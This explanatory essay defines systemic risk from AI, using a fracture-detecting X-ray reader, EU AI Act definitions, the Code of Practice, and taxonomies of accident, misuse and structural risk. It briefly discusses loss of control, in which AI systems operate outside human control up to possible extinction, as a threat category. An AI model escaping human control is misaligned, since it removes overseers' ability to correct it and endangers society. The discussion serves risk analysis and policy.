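# Systemic Risks of AI Development, from Unemployment to Extinction

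## Ordinary technology risk and how it is managed

Artificial intelligence can do damage on very different scales. A program that reads X-rays can miss a broken wrist and harm one patient. Researchers and governments also worry about harm to systems that whole societies depend on, such as the labour market, the financial system or the state, and, at the extreme, about human extinction. These larger dangers are usually called systemic risks, meaning the chance that AI damages or disables a system society depends on, causing more harm than separate individual failures would add up to. Official bodies use the term in conflicting ways. It often covers both mass unemployment and extinction, although economists can track employment every month but have no way to observe an extinction in advance.

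Ordinary technology risk is the chance that a product or application with a known use will harm identifiable people in a way that someone can count, contain and correct. Most AI in use carries this kind of risk or hardly any. *Risk levels*, a guide to EU law from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists spam filters, product suggestions, customer service chatbots and AI in computer games among applications with no particular risk.

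### Narrow applications and general-purpose AI

A narrow application is an AI system for one task in a known setting, such as finding fractures on X-rays. General-purpose AI performs many kinds of task. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review by more than 100 experts, gives GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as examples. Developers train such models on very large and varied datasets, and other firms then build products with them, so a tutoring app, a bank's help desk and a tool that drafts medical notes can all use the same model.

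Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model loses the label as newer ones overtake it. Few firms can compete to build them. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

An AI agent uses tools to take a series of actions toward a goal, with little human direction at each step. A coding agent, for instance, can open files, change them, run the program and try again when it crashes. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent may have already acted on its mistake by the time anyone looks. Bengio and colleagues give this as the reason agents pose heightened risks.

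The main difference for risk management is what the maker knows beforehand. The maker of an X-ray reader can write down what the product is for and who will use it, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list its uses because other people will invent most of them. Maham and Küspert (2023) point out in *Governing General Purpose AI* that a shortcoming in one such model could also spread to thousands of systems that other firms have built on it.

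### Probability, severity and expected loss

Risk has two ingredients. Under the EU's AI Act, whose definitions appear in the European Commission's *Article 3*, risk means the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, and the product is the expected loss:

expected loss = probability of the harm × size of the loss

In an invented example, a hospital reads 10,000 wrist X-rays a year. One in 2,000 leads to a missed fracture for which the hospital has to pay, and the average payment is $40,000. The expected loss is 1/2,000 × $40,000 = $20 per X-ray, or $200,000 a year. A safeguard that halves the number of misses is therefore worth up to $10 per X-ray.

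Multiplying probability by loss hides how large a single loss could be, though. A one-in-two-million chance of losing $40 million also has an expected loss of $20. The hospital can absorb five payments of $40,000 in a normal year, but it might not survive a single payment of $40 million. Expected loss is therefore a good guide when losses are small relative to whoever bears them and happen often enough to average out, but a much worse guide to rare disasters.

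### From intended use to recall: an X-ray reader

OsteoDetect, a program from the American company Imagen Technologies, looks for fractures of the distal radius, the wrist end of the larger forearm bone. It draws a box around any fracture it finds on a copy of the X-ray. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, reviewed the program through a pathway for new types of device with low to moderate risk. RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN180005* dates the decision to 24 May 2018, 108 days after the application arrived. The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics republishes, is detailed enough to show most of the usual steps in risk management in a real case.

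The sequence starts with the intended use, which Imagen kept narrow. OsteoDetect is for patients aged 22 or older with a suspected fracture of the distal radius, and it analyzes only two standard views of the wrist taken on three named models of X-ray machine. A filter checks the labels in each image file, such as age and body part, and blocks ineligible images from reaching the algorithm.

The summary lists four hazards. A false alarm can lead to unnecessary follow-up or treatment. A miss can delay treatment, and the danger is greater if the clinician trusts the absence of a box and looks less carefully at the original image. Staff may use the software on the wrong patients or with the wrong machine. The software may also crash or return its result late. Imagen's hazard analysis recorded the severity, probability and causes of each hazardous event, the control against it, and the check that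 the control worked.

Imagen then tested the software on 1,000 images it had not used in development, randomly sampled from patients who had wrist X-rays over a six-month period. Three hand surgeons examined every image independently, and their majority view counted as the correct answer. OsteoDetect flagged 92.1% of the images with a fracture and correctly cleared 90.2% of those without one. It did worse on side views of wrists that had already had surgery, where it raised a false alarm on 25% of the images without a fracture, compared with about 5% for other wrists. This weakness came to light only because a third of the test images came from patients who had had surgery, which shows why a test set has to resemble the patients on whom the software will be used.

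What error rate is acceptable? Imagen had chosen the software's cut-off so that it would catch an estimated 95% of fractures, and on the new images it fell a little short. The FDA authorised it anyway, because the comparison that mattered was with clinicians working alone. In a second study, 24 doctors and physician assistants each read 200 cases twice, once with OsteoDetect and once without, at least a month apart. The main measure was the area under the curve, a score for how well a reader separates fractures from healthy bones, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. It rose from 0.840 to 0.889. The raw counts are easier to picture:

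| Result of 4,800 readings | Without OsteoDetect | With OsteoDetect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fractures found | 1,596 | 1,715 |
| Fractures missed | 540 | 421 |
| False alarms | 296 | 228 |
| Correctly cleared | 2,368 | 2,436 |

Clinicians who had the software still missed about one fracture in five. In practice, an error rate was acceptable if it improved on existing care, and the FDA concluded that OsteoDetect was unlikely to increase either kind of error. The evidence is decent but limited, because both studies used stored images and did not measure what happens to patients in a busy emergency room.

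The instructions divide responsibility between clinicians and Imagen. Clinicians must look at the original X-ray alongside the annotated copy and must not use the software's output as their primary reading, so they remain responsible for the diagnosis. Imagen is responsible for the software and the accuracy of its labelling. EU law similarly distinguishes the provider, who puts an AI system on the market, from the deployer, who uses it.

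Insurance is private and separate from the FDA's review. Hospitals and doctors typically insure against malpractice claims, and manufacturers against claims over defective products. An insurer estimates how often claims will come and how large they will be, then charges the expected loss plus a margin for expenses and years with unusually high claims. Premiums spread the cost of claims and can also reduce risk. If an insurer charges more to a clinic with sloppy procedures, the clinic has a reason to fix them before anyone gets hurt.

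Monitoring begins after a product is sold. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025), guidance from the body that advises England's National Health Service on treatments, allows urgent care services to use four fracture-detection products for two years while their makers collect more evidence. In one study of BoneView, one of the four, emergency physicians caught 61% of fractures alone and 74% with the software. NICE restricted a fifth product, qMSK, to research because no study had compared clinicians with and without it. The makers of the four products must confirm to NICE every year that the work is under way, and NICE can withdraw the guidance if it is not. The missing evidence includes how often the software fails and why. NICE also warned that staff who rely on the software may lose their own skill over time, and suggested that they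 interpret each X-ray before seeing the AI's result.

The last resort is recall, which the EU defines as returning a system to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 AI devices that the FDA had cleared against its recall database. Sixty of them, or 6.3%, had been recalled at least once. There were 182 recalls in total, of which 109 concerned errors of diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for factors such as the type of manufacturer and the medical specialty. This correlation cannot prove that better tests would have prevented the recalls, but it is what one would expect if testing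 catches faults early.

### Six conditions

This sequence depends on six facts about wrist fractures and hospitals that are easy to take for granted: the use is known, there are many comparable cases, failures are largely independent of one another, victims and causes can be identified, someone can pay for the losses, and there is time to correct mistakes.

Test results are meaningful only for a known use. OsteoDetect's 92.1% figure comes from tests on adult wrists with three models of machine, so a doctor can't use it to judge how well the product would work on a child's ankle. The hazard list also depends on a known use, because nobody can list the ways a product might fail at a job that nobody has thought of yet.

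When many cases are comparable, accidents can be measured as a rate. Fractures of the distal radius make up about a sixth of all fractures in American emergency rooms, according to the FDA's summary, so any hospital soon has enough of them to notice a rise in missed fractures. Regulators benefit in a similar way from having many similar products to compare. By December 2025, the FDA's list of more than 1,300 AI devices included 1,039 radiology tools, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026).

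Independence between claims makes insurance cheap. The invented hospital, with 10,000 X-rays a year and a one-in-2,000 chance of a claim on each, should expect five claims a year. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation (the typical size of a year's departure from the average) is about √5, or 2.2 claims. That is 45% of the average, an uncomfortable swing for one hospital. An insurer that covers 100 such hospitals expects 500 claims a year, with a standard deviation of about 22, or only 4.5% of the average, so it can set a premium with some confidence and keep a modest reserve.

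But this calculation holds only if failures at different hospitals are independent. Even software that reads X-rays meets this condition only in part, because a faulty update could reach every customer at once. The main protection against a faulty update is a clinician who still looks at the original image.

Identifiable victims and causes matter most to the courts. When a fracture is missed, the patient can be identified, and an expert can compare the original X-ray on file with the annotated copy to judge whether the software, the clinician or neither was at fault. Money can roughly compensate for the loss. The loss is also small enough for a hospital, a manufacturer or an insurer to pay without going bankrupt, which matters because a right to compensation is worth little if the defendant has no money.

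There is also time to correct mistakes. In the NHS, a radiologist or specially trained radiographer issues a definitive report on each X-ray, sometimes days or weeks after the first reading, and the hospital can call the patient back if the first reader missed something. Problems with the product as a whole are corrected more slowly, through recalls. Lee and colleagues found that 59% of the recalls in their study were still unresolved when it ended, and 20 had been open for more than three years. Such delays are tolerable when the harm in the meantime is a limited number of delayed diagnoses.

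Systemic risks are harder to manage because they break one or more of these conditions, and extinction would break nearly all of them.

### Ordinary does not mean minor

Ordinary risks can still be large. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. On both flights, control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. This was an ordinary technology risk by the definition above. The aircraft had a known use, the victims were identifiable, and investigators could trace the cause from the flight recorders. Boeing could pay compensation, and US regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months while the company changed the design. However, these conditions do not guarantee that anyone acts in time. The aircraft stayed in service for the more than four months between the two crashes.

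Aviation and medicine became safer largely by studying their failures. After two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight in 1954, British investigators put a Comet fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside until the metal cracked. The cause was metal fatigue, and later airliners had stronger structures around their fuselage openings. In the 1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists began to collect malpractice claims that insurers had closed, and found that many of the deaths and brain injuries began with breathing problems. In the same decade anaesthetists made blood-oxygen monitors standard equipment. Deaths under anaesthesia fell steeply in the second half of the twentieth century, though researchers still disagree about how much of the fall was due to the monitors.

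## What makes a risk systemic

Economists developed the idea of systemic risk largely by studying banks, which lend to one another, so the failure of one can cause another to fail. By contrast, when one hospital misses a fracture, the hospital across town is no more likely to miss one. Researchers and lawmakers later borrowed the term "systemic risk" for AI, but for different purposes.

### The idea in finance

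An invented example shows how losses spread. Bank A loses $10 million on a property loan. Its capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, is only $8 million, so it fails. It then has to sell its other assets in a hurry and loses another $6 million. Bank B had lent money to A and gets back $8 million less than it lent. B has only $5 million of capital, so it fails too, loses $6 million on its own hurried sales, and leaves its lender, bank C, $9 million short. C has $12 million of capital and survives. Together the three banks have lost $22 million, of which $10 million came from the original loan and $12 million from the hurried sales.

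*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) collects several existing definitions, which emphasize different aspects of systemic risk. George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott (2003) defined it as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components". Steven Schwarcz (2008) focused on how losses spread after an event sets them off along a chain of institutions or markets. A 2010 definition in EU financial law focuses on the consequences, and covers any disruption of the financial system that could seriously harm the EU's internal market and the real economy, meaning production and jobs outside finance.

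Schwarcz's definition fits the three banks well, because each loss led to the next. Kaufman and Scott's doesn't quite fit, because bank C has not failed. Whether the EU's definition fits depends on whether the businesses that used to borrow from A and B can find credit elsewhere, which the example leaves out.

People who work in finance can tolerate this ambiguity because they roughly agree on what the system is. With AI, the system at risk might be the labour market, the internet, a country's hospitals or the state. Another new question is whether the risk has to come from a particular kind of AI model.

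### Three meanings for AI

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) uses "systemic risks" for broad societal risks of AI deployment that go beyond the capabilities of individual models. Its examples range from job losses to copyright infringement, which would not usually count as systemic risks in banking. They all come from the widespread use of AI. For example, if most of a translator's clients and competitors use chatbots, pay may fall across the profession, which is a broader harm than one translator losing work. The example closest to the banking sense is market concentration. If hospitals and banks all rely on the same few AI systems, a single bug could disrupt them all at once.

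In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues keep the basic idea, defining systemic risks as those that result from widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. They discuss only two, the effects on the labour market and on human autonomy (people's ability to make informed choices and act on them).

EU law starts from the model instead. Under Article 3(65) of the AI Act, a systemic risk has to meet three conditions at once:

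- It is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU's market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that other firms build on it.

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. To make this workable, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train it. A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. A computer doing a billion billion of them per second would take about 116 days to reach the threshold. The European Commission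 can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

Hacker and colleagues argue that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for a model to count as systemically risky. If they were sufficient, a frontier model with near-perfect safeguards would count simply because it was advanced.

The word "specific" is harder to interpret. It could mean that a whole category of risk, such as help with cyberattacks, exists only with the most advanced models. Almost nothing would qualify, because older models can help with cyberattacks too. On a much looser reading, the risk only has to involve abilities that advanced models have, even if other models share them. Writing text would be enough, so false statements and discrimination could count. Hacker and colleagues would like the law to be this open, but they conclude that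 it better supports a comparison of risk levels. Under this reading, a risk is specific to the most advanced models if its combined probability and severity are significantly higher with them than with less advanced ones. A risk that is about equally high with both does not count as systemic, however high it is.

Theodoros Karathanasis, a legal researcher, finds the wording of Article 3(65) ambiguous for another reason. According to Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting "Systemic Risks" into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, a summary of his paper, "high-impact" and "significant impact" sound alike, but the first refers to the source of the risk and the second to the size of its effect on the market. Karathanasis asks whether AI companies will exploit the vagueness. A company could, for example, concede that a risk is serious but deny that it is systemic.

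### The Code's nine characteristics

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, puts the definition into a form that companies can apply. It is voluntary, and independent experts led the drafting. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk. Appendix 1 to that chapter has three "essential" characteristics, which simply restate the conditions of Article 3(65), and six "contributing" ones:

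- **Capability-dependent:** the risk grows as models become more capable, or first appears at the frontier.
- **Reach-dependent:** the risk grows as more people and businesses use the model.
- **High velocity:** harm can arrive faster than anyone can respond.
- **Compounding or cascading:** the risk can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions.
- **Difficult or impossible to reverse:** the changes last, or take extraordinary effort to undo.
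- **Asymmetric impact:** a few people or events can cause disproportionate damage.

Schwarcz defines systemic risk by chain reactions, but the Code treats them as only a contributing characteristic. A risk can therefore be systemic under the Code without spreading from one institution to another, as long as it spreads from a model into the products built on it.

The appendix also specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Companies identify any further systemic risks themselves, using a long list of examples. These include economic security, privacy, the environment and democratic processes, but unemployment does not appear by name.

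The legal definition allows selections other than this one. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), an expert survey that predates the Code, used the same definition but divided the risks mentioned in the Act differently. Its four categories included harmful bias and the disruption of critical sectors but not loss of control.

### A broader framework

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh think the EU definition is too narrow. They draw four dimensions of systemic risk from earlier work on finance, nuclear safety and complex systems. The first is scale, meaning that the harm affects a large part of a system. The second is collective harm, which goes beyond the total of individual injuries, as when courts can no longer trust evidence. The third is irreversibility. The fourth is complexity, meaning that connections between the parts let failures spread in ways nobody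 can fully predict.

They also distinguish four levels at which AI could create such a risk. At the level of a single model, hundreds of products may depend on it and inherit its faults. At the level of several models, separate systems with similar training data may make the same mistake, such as selling the same shares during a market panic. AI can also become part of a large online platform, whose recommendations spread harmful output or feed back into what people see. Lastly, it can become part of an institution. A police force that uses software trained on biased records may send more officers to the same neighbourhoods and entrench the bias.

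This framework is closer to the banking idea of systemic risk because it covers connections as well as the properties of individual models. Its weakness is that it excludes very little. Hacker and colleagues apply it to large-scale discrimination, false statements by AI and environmental damage, and find that all three can qualify. They exclude isolated cases. ChatGPT falsely linked a Norwegian man to child murder, and the harm to him was serious, but it would not be systemic if such errors remained exceptional. They give no figure for how many such errors would make the risk systemic.

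### Where the definitions conflict

The clearest disagreement is about unemployment and loss of control (AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it).

| Source | What makes a risk systemic | Unemployment | Loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bengio, 2025 edition | It comes from AI deployment and goes beyond the capabilities of single models | Systemic | Malfunction |
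| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 edition | It results from widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI | Systemic | Malfunction |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | It is specific to high-impact capabilities, affects the EU market and can spread at scale | Not named; economic security is an example to consider | Specified systemic risk |
| Hacker and colleagues | Scale, collective harm, irreversibility and complexity | Not one of their test cases | Not one of their test cases |

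A briefing on the systemic risks of AI could therefore be about jobs or about loss of control, depending on which document its writers consulted. The labels do not reflect severity either. The 2025 report classifies loss of control as a malfunction and copyright infringement as a systemic risk, even though, according to Bengio, the outcomes that researchers have proposed for loss of control include human extinction.

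Both editions sort risks by cause. Malicious use requires somebody who wants to do harm. Malfunctions are failures of an AI system to work as intended, and a system that has escaped control would be an extreme case. The systemic category covers the remaining risks, where widespread use can cause harm even if every system works properly and nobody means any harm. For example, software that replaces clerks usually works as their employer intended.

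The bodies behind these documents also had different jobs. The international review exists to inform governments and makes no policy recommendations, so its calling a risk systemic places no obligations on anyone. The first edition covered a wide range of topics, and *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticised it for not explaining how the experts chose the risks or whether the lists were complete. The 2026 edition is narrower and explains why. After consultation, Bengio and colleagues limited it to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, where uncertainty is greatest, to complement other work, including that of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. They left out bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright.

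In EU law, by contrast, the term helps decide which companies have extra obligations. The chairs who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have them. The law is based on the EU's power to harmonise its internal market, which may explain why Article 3(65) refers to the market. Hacker and colleagues want to drop the market condition because discrimination can violate people's rights without an obvious economic effect.

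The choice of the four specified risks was partly political. During the negotiations, some participants wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers. Others wanted equal attention for fundamental rights, where harm may be more likely in the near term but compliance costs are harder for companies to predict. Hacker and colleagues describe the outcome as a compromise, though one that clearly favours the extreme dangers. The drafters could also draw on the Act's preamble, where the European Commission's *Recital 110* includes economic security among its examples of systemic risk. But the recital's list of risks singled out by international approaches covers problems of control, weapons and offensive cyber capabilities, and does not mention jobs.

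### The "most advanced models" test

Suppose a new model gives real help to people who want to make a chemical weapon, and earlier models could not. The risk is specific to the most advanced models, so it meets that condition of the EU definition. Two years later, developers have released much better models, and many ordinary ones can give the same help. The original model is still as dangerous, and more people may now have access to such help. But because the model is no longer among the most advanced, its risk may no longer count as systemic.

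Hacker and colleagues call this the moving target problem. They add that if progress stalled and many models reached the same level, nobody could tell which were the most advanced. The test can also miss a small model that has become part of critical infrastructure, and the FLOP threshold can cover a huge model that hardly anyone uses.

A fixed FLOP threshold creates the opposite problem, because it covers more models every year as developers use more computing power. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter warned in 2025 that, by some estimates, hundreds of models might exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years. Most of those would be far from the frontier. The chairs urged the Commission to update the threshold, let companies contest the presumption quickly, and explore measures of capability as well as computing power.

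There is still a good case for a clear numerical line, even an imperfect one. A developer can estimate how much computing power a training run will use before it starts, and so knows whether extra obligations are likely. A regulator can check the figure without settling an argument about what "advanced" means. A vague standard gives large companies room to negotiate and leaves small ones unsure whether they need a lawyer. It would also be unwise to wait until a model has done widespread damage before classifying it as risky.

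Hacker and colleagues agree that lawmakers may limit the heaviest obligations to certain models, based on computing power, test scores, release date or company size, to spare smaller firms and focus enforcement. But they argue that the AI Act confuses this choice with the definition of systemic risk. Similarly, a speed limit of 50 km/h is a useful rule, but it does not define dangerous driving.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, sets a clear threshold that doesn't depend on how capable the most advanced systems are. It places special obligations on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so an old platform stays covered as long as it keeps its users. But users can be counted only after release, which is late if the worry is a model that helps people make weapons.

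### Four cases

A risk is systemic only if it could harm the system itself, so a shared defect is not enough, even when it is widespread and deadly. The largest car recall in American history covered about 67 million airbags, all made by the Japanese supplier Takata and installed in cars from 19 manufacturers. The airbags could explode and spray metal fragments at the people they were supposed to protect, and some people were killed. Yet the road system kept working, and the total harm was roughly the sum of the individual deaths and injuries plus the cost of replacing the airbags.

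The CrowdStrike outage disrupted several systems. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers of Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of an attack. The update made Windows crash, and many machines crashed again whenever they restarted. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but Falcon's customers included airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because it had lost track of where its crews were.

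No AI model caused the outage, so Article 3(65) does not apply, but the case is still a useful test because a widely used AI model could fail in the same way. In the framework of Hacker and colleagues, the outage resembles a failure at the level of a single model and meets the criteria of scale and complexity, though most of the damage was reversible. Schwarcz's definition fits only in part. Most of the computers crashed at the same time because they had received the same file, not because one had infected another. The chain of failures came afterwards, when a crashed scheduling system left a crew in one city and its aircraft in another. Whether an "entire system" broke down is also doubtful, since most flights worldwide still took off.

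The sexualised images on X are a harder case. Around the turn of 2026, users of the social network asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images, and some of the results appeared to show children. Grok could post its images directly on X, where other users could see and share them. Hacker and colleagues call this "a nearly perfect example" of the risk that arises when AI and a platform are combined. An image generator on someone's own computer can do similar harm, but it has no built-in audience of millions.

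The EU definition fits this case poorly. Older and simpler image generators can also undress people in photographs, so the risk is probably not specific to the most advanced models. The Code lists non-consensual intimate images only among the examples that companies should consider. The Digital Services Act fits better because it deals with how platforms spread illegal content.

It is less certain whether the harm went beyond the sum of individual injuries. Each person in the images is an identifiable victim, and in that respect this is an ordinary technology risk on a large scale. The risk would become systemic if, for instance, so many women stopped posting or speaking in public that political debate suffered. That is plausible, but much harder to measure than the number of images.

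An asteroid strike can be catastrophic without being a failure of a system's connections. About 66 million years ago, an asteroid roughly 10 km wide hit what is now Mexico, and most of the dinosaurs died out. A similar impact today could kill billions of people. It would easily meet any definition's requirement of scale or irreversibility, and it would also fit the wording of the EU's financial definition, because it would close most banks. But the blast, the fires and the darkened sky would do their damage even if banks had never lent to each other and no computers were connected.

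A much smaller asteroid could have systemic effects if it hit the part of Taiwan where factories make most of the world's advanced computer chips, because car plants and hospitals thousands of kilometres away would run short of equipment. The shock can come from outside the system, as it can in finance. The damage is systemic when it spreads because people and institutions depend on one another.

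### A working definition

From here on, **systemic risk** again has the broad meaning of the chance that AI damages or disables a system on which a society depends, beyond the sum of separate failures. Such a risk need not involve a frontier model or affect the EU market. It also need not involve a chain of failures, because many small effects can also wear a system down. "Specified systemic risks" refers only to the four in the Code.

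Mass unemployment can meet this definition. If one firm replaces ten clerks with software, the clerks can look for work at other firms. If most firms do this in the same year, the clerks compete for the few jobs left, shops lose customers, and the government pays more in benefits while collecting less in tax. This does more damage than the same number of layoffs spread over different years and industries.

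Systemic risks are easily confused with catastrophic and existential ones. A **catastrophic** risk threatens enormous harm, however it comes about. A large asteroid strike would be catastrophic without being systemic, and the CrowdStrike outage was systemic but did too little harm to be catastrophic. An **existential** risk threatens human extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term prospects. Most catastrophes, including most wars and pandemics, fall well short of that.

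A **structural** risk arises when AI changes incentives or the balance of power and causes harm without any malfunction or harmful intent. For example, two companies create a structural risk if each shortens its safety tests for fear that the other will release a product first. The risk may become systemic if hospitals or power companies rely on those products. Mass unemployment could be both structural and systemic, since it could come from software that works well and employers who only want to cut costs.

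Extinction would be catastrophic and existential however it happened, but only some routes to it are systemic. If someone used AI to design a weapon that killed everyone directly, the event would be more like an asteroid strike than a series of bank failures. The risk would be systemic if people lost control of AI systems that ran the electricity supply, the factories and the armed forces, because everything else would depend on those systems and the damage could spread much further than the original failure.

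## How large-scale AI risks are classified

Some researchers classify large-scale AI risks by cause, others by the kind of harm or by who is responsible. The choice affects which remedies look sensible, and a poor one can lead researchers to overlook a risk that fits none of the categories.

### Accident, misuse and structure

In the late 2010s, most writers on AI risk divided it into accidents, such as a self-driving car misreading the road, and misuse, such as faking a politician's voice. These correspond roughly to what Bengio and colleagues call malfunctions and malicious use. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that both categories focus on the last step in a chain of causes. They proposed also considering structure, meaning the environment and incentives that shape people's decisions.

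The same technology can cause harm in all three ways. Suppose two nuclear powers use AI to analyse data from satellites, radar and undersea sensors, to warn of an attack and to track each other's weapons.

An accident could take the form of a false alarm. In September 1983, long before modern AI, a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the alarm was false. AI could make a similar mistake in conditions its developers never tested. In *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) warned that even the most advanced AI tools can fail unpredictably, and included weapons platforms among the critical systems where such failures could do serious harm.

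As for misuse, a hacker could feed the system forged radar data to provoke a war, or a general who already wanted one could fake an alert as a pretext.

The structural danger arises when the technology works well. Nuclear deterrence requires that enough of each country's missiles survive an attack for it to strike back. In a hypothetical example, two countries each have 100 missiles, and 80 would survive a surprise attack because they are on submarines or mobile launchers. Either government can wait if it receives an ambiguous warning. Then AI becomes so good at finding submarines and launchers that only five missiles would survive. In a crisis, a government that waits could lose 95 missiles, so it is under pressure to fire first, and it knows that its rival is under the same pressure. War could follow even if every sensor was accurate and neither side wanted to fight.

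Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not claim to know how plausible this is. But an investigator who looked only for someone who had made a mistake or meant harm could find nobody and miss the cause. It helps more to ask whether the danger would shrink if one person behaved differently. A better engineer might prevent the false alarm, and a guard might stop the hacker. A calmer president would help a little, but 95 missiles would still be exposed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare cases like the last one to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

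They also see a structural mechanism in job losses. An employer who refuses to replace workers with machines barely changes the national total.

An apparent accident can also have structural causes. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car's vision system, which commentators had first blamed, had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that overly sensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

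Malice, mistakes and incentives often combine, so it makes more sense to look for all three in every case than to insist on one label. People also disagree about what the labels mean. In the discussion under the online post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter placed negligent but unintended disasters between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He would keep "structural" for cases in which no particular person or organisation was at fault, which would probably exclude the Uber self-driving car crash. A broader definition would cover any risk for which incentives were an especially important cause, but *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, warns that this would make the category's boundaries vague.

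### What the literature covers

Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) based *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* on a review of academic literature. They searched three databases for documents that combined AI with phrases such as "systemic risk", "existential risk" or "societal impact", and found 1,452 after removing duplicates. Three researchers independently screened every title and abstract, then checked 112 documents more closely and kept 86. The team used these to draw up 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources of risk, meaning causes or contributing factors.

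Uuk and colleagues list the categories alphabetically. Grouping them by subject makes them easier to take in:

| Subject | Categories | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economy and nature | Economy; environment; harms to non-humans | Job losses, financial instability, pollution, suffering of animals or AI |
| Politics and rights | Democracy; discrimination; fundamental rights; information | Loss of trust in institutions, large-scale bias |
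| Control and power | Control; governance; power | AI acting against human interests, failed oversight, power in few hands |
| Conflict | Security; warfare | Arms races, cyber warfare, biological weapons |
| Lasting change | Irreversible change | Permanent damage to social structures or relationships |

The 50 sources of risk are varied and include the ability to automate jobs, biased training data, terrorist access to AI, energy-intensive computing and heavy reliance on a few providers.

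Uuk and colleagues record what the literature contains without judging whether it is plausible. Their first version is based on a rapid review of the 86 documents, a significant portion of which had not been peer reviewed. The search terms may also have skewed the results. A labour economist can write about AI and wages without using any of them, so the search could easily have missed good evidence on unemployment.

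In a larger project at MIT, *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks, partly to clear up confusion over names. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to a government watching its citizens. On average, a framework covered only 8 of the 24 kinds of risk the team distinguished, and none covered more than 20. Just 7% of the frameworks dealt with risks from several AI systems interacting.

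The repository sorts risks by domain and by cause. Its seven domains, such as misinformation or malicious use, are divided into the 24 subdomains. The classification by cause is based on whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it comes before or after deployment. The frameworks attributed 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to humans. The rest went under "other", which covers both interactions between people and AI and cases where the cause was unclear.

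This causal scheme has no separate category for structural causes. When many firms replace staff with AI in the same year, the harm appears human and intentional because each firm expects its own layoffs, but it may be that no firm intended the wider slump. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that assigning risks to either humans or AI simplifies cases in which both contribute.

### Where unemployment and extinction fit

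Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify societal harm by accountability, using a series of questions:

1. Is one group, such as a company or an army, mainly accountable for creating the technology? If not, the type is "diffusion of responsibility".
2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, the impact was "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, it was "worse than expected".
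4. Did they intend to harm anyone? If not, the type is "willful indifference".
5. Were they acting for a state? If so, the type is state weaponization, and otherwise criminal weaponization.

The classification covers every case because each question has only two answers. Critch and Russell point out that this alone doesn't make it useful, since sorting events by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case. They want a classification to reveal new risks or suggest remedies, and their first question helps with that. In the "flash crash" of 2010, for example, trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes, a danger that checking each company's program separately could have missed.

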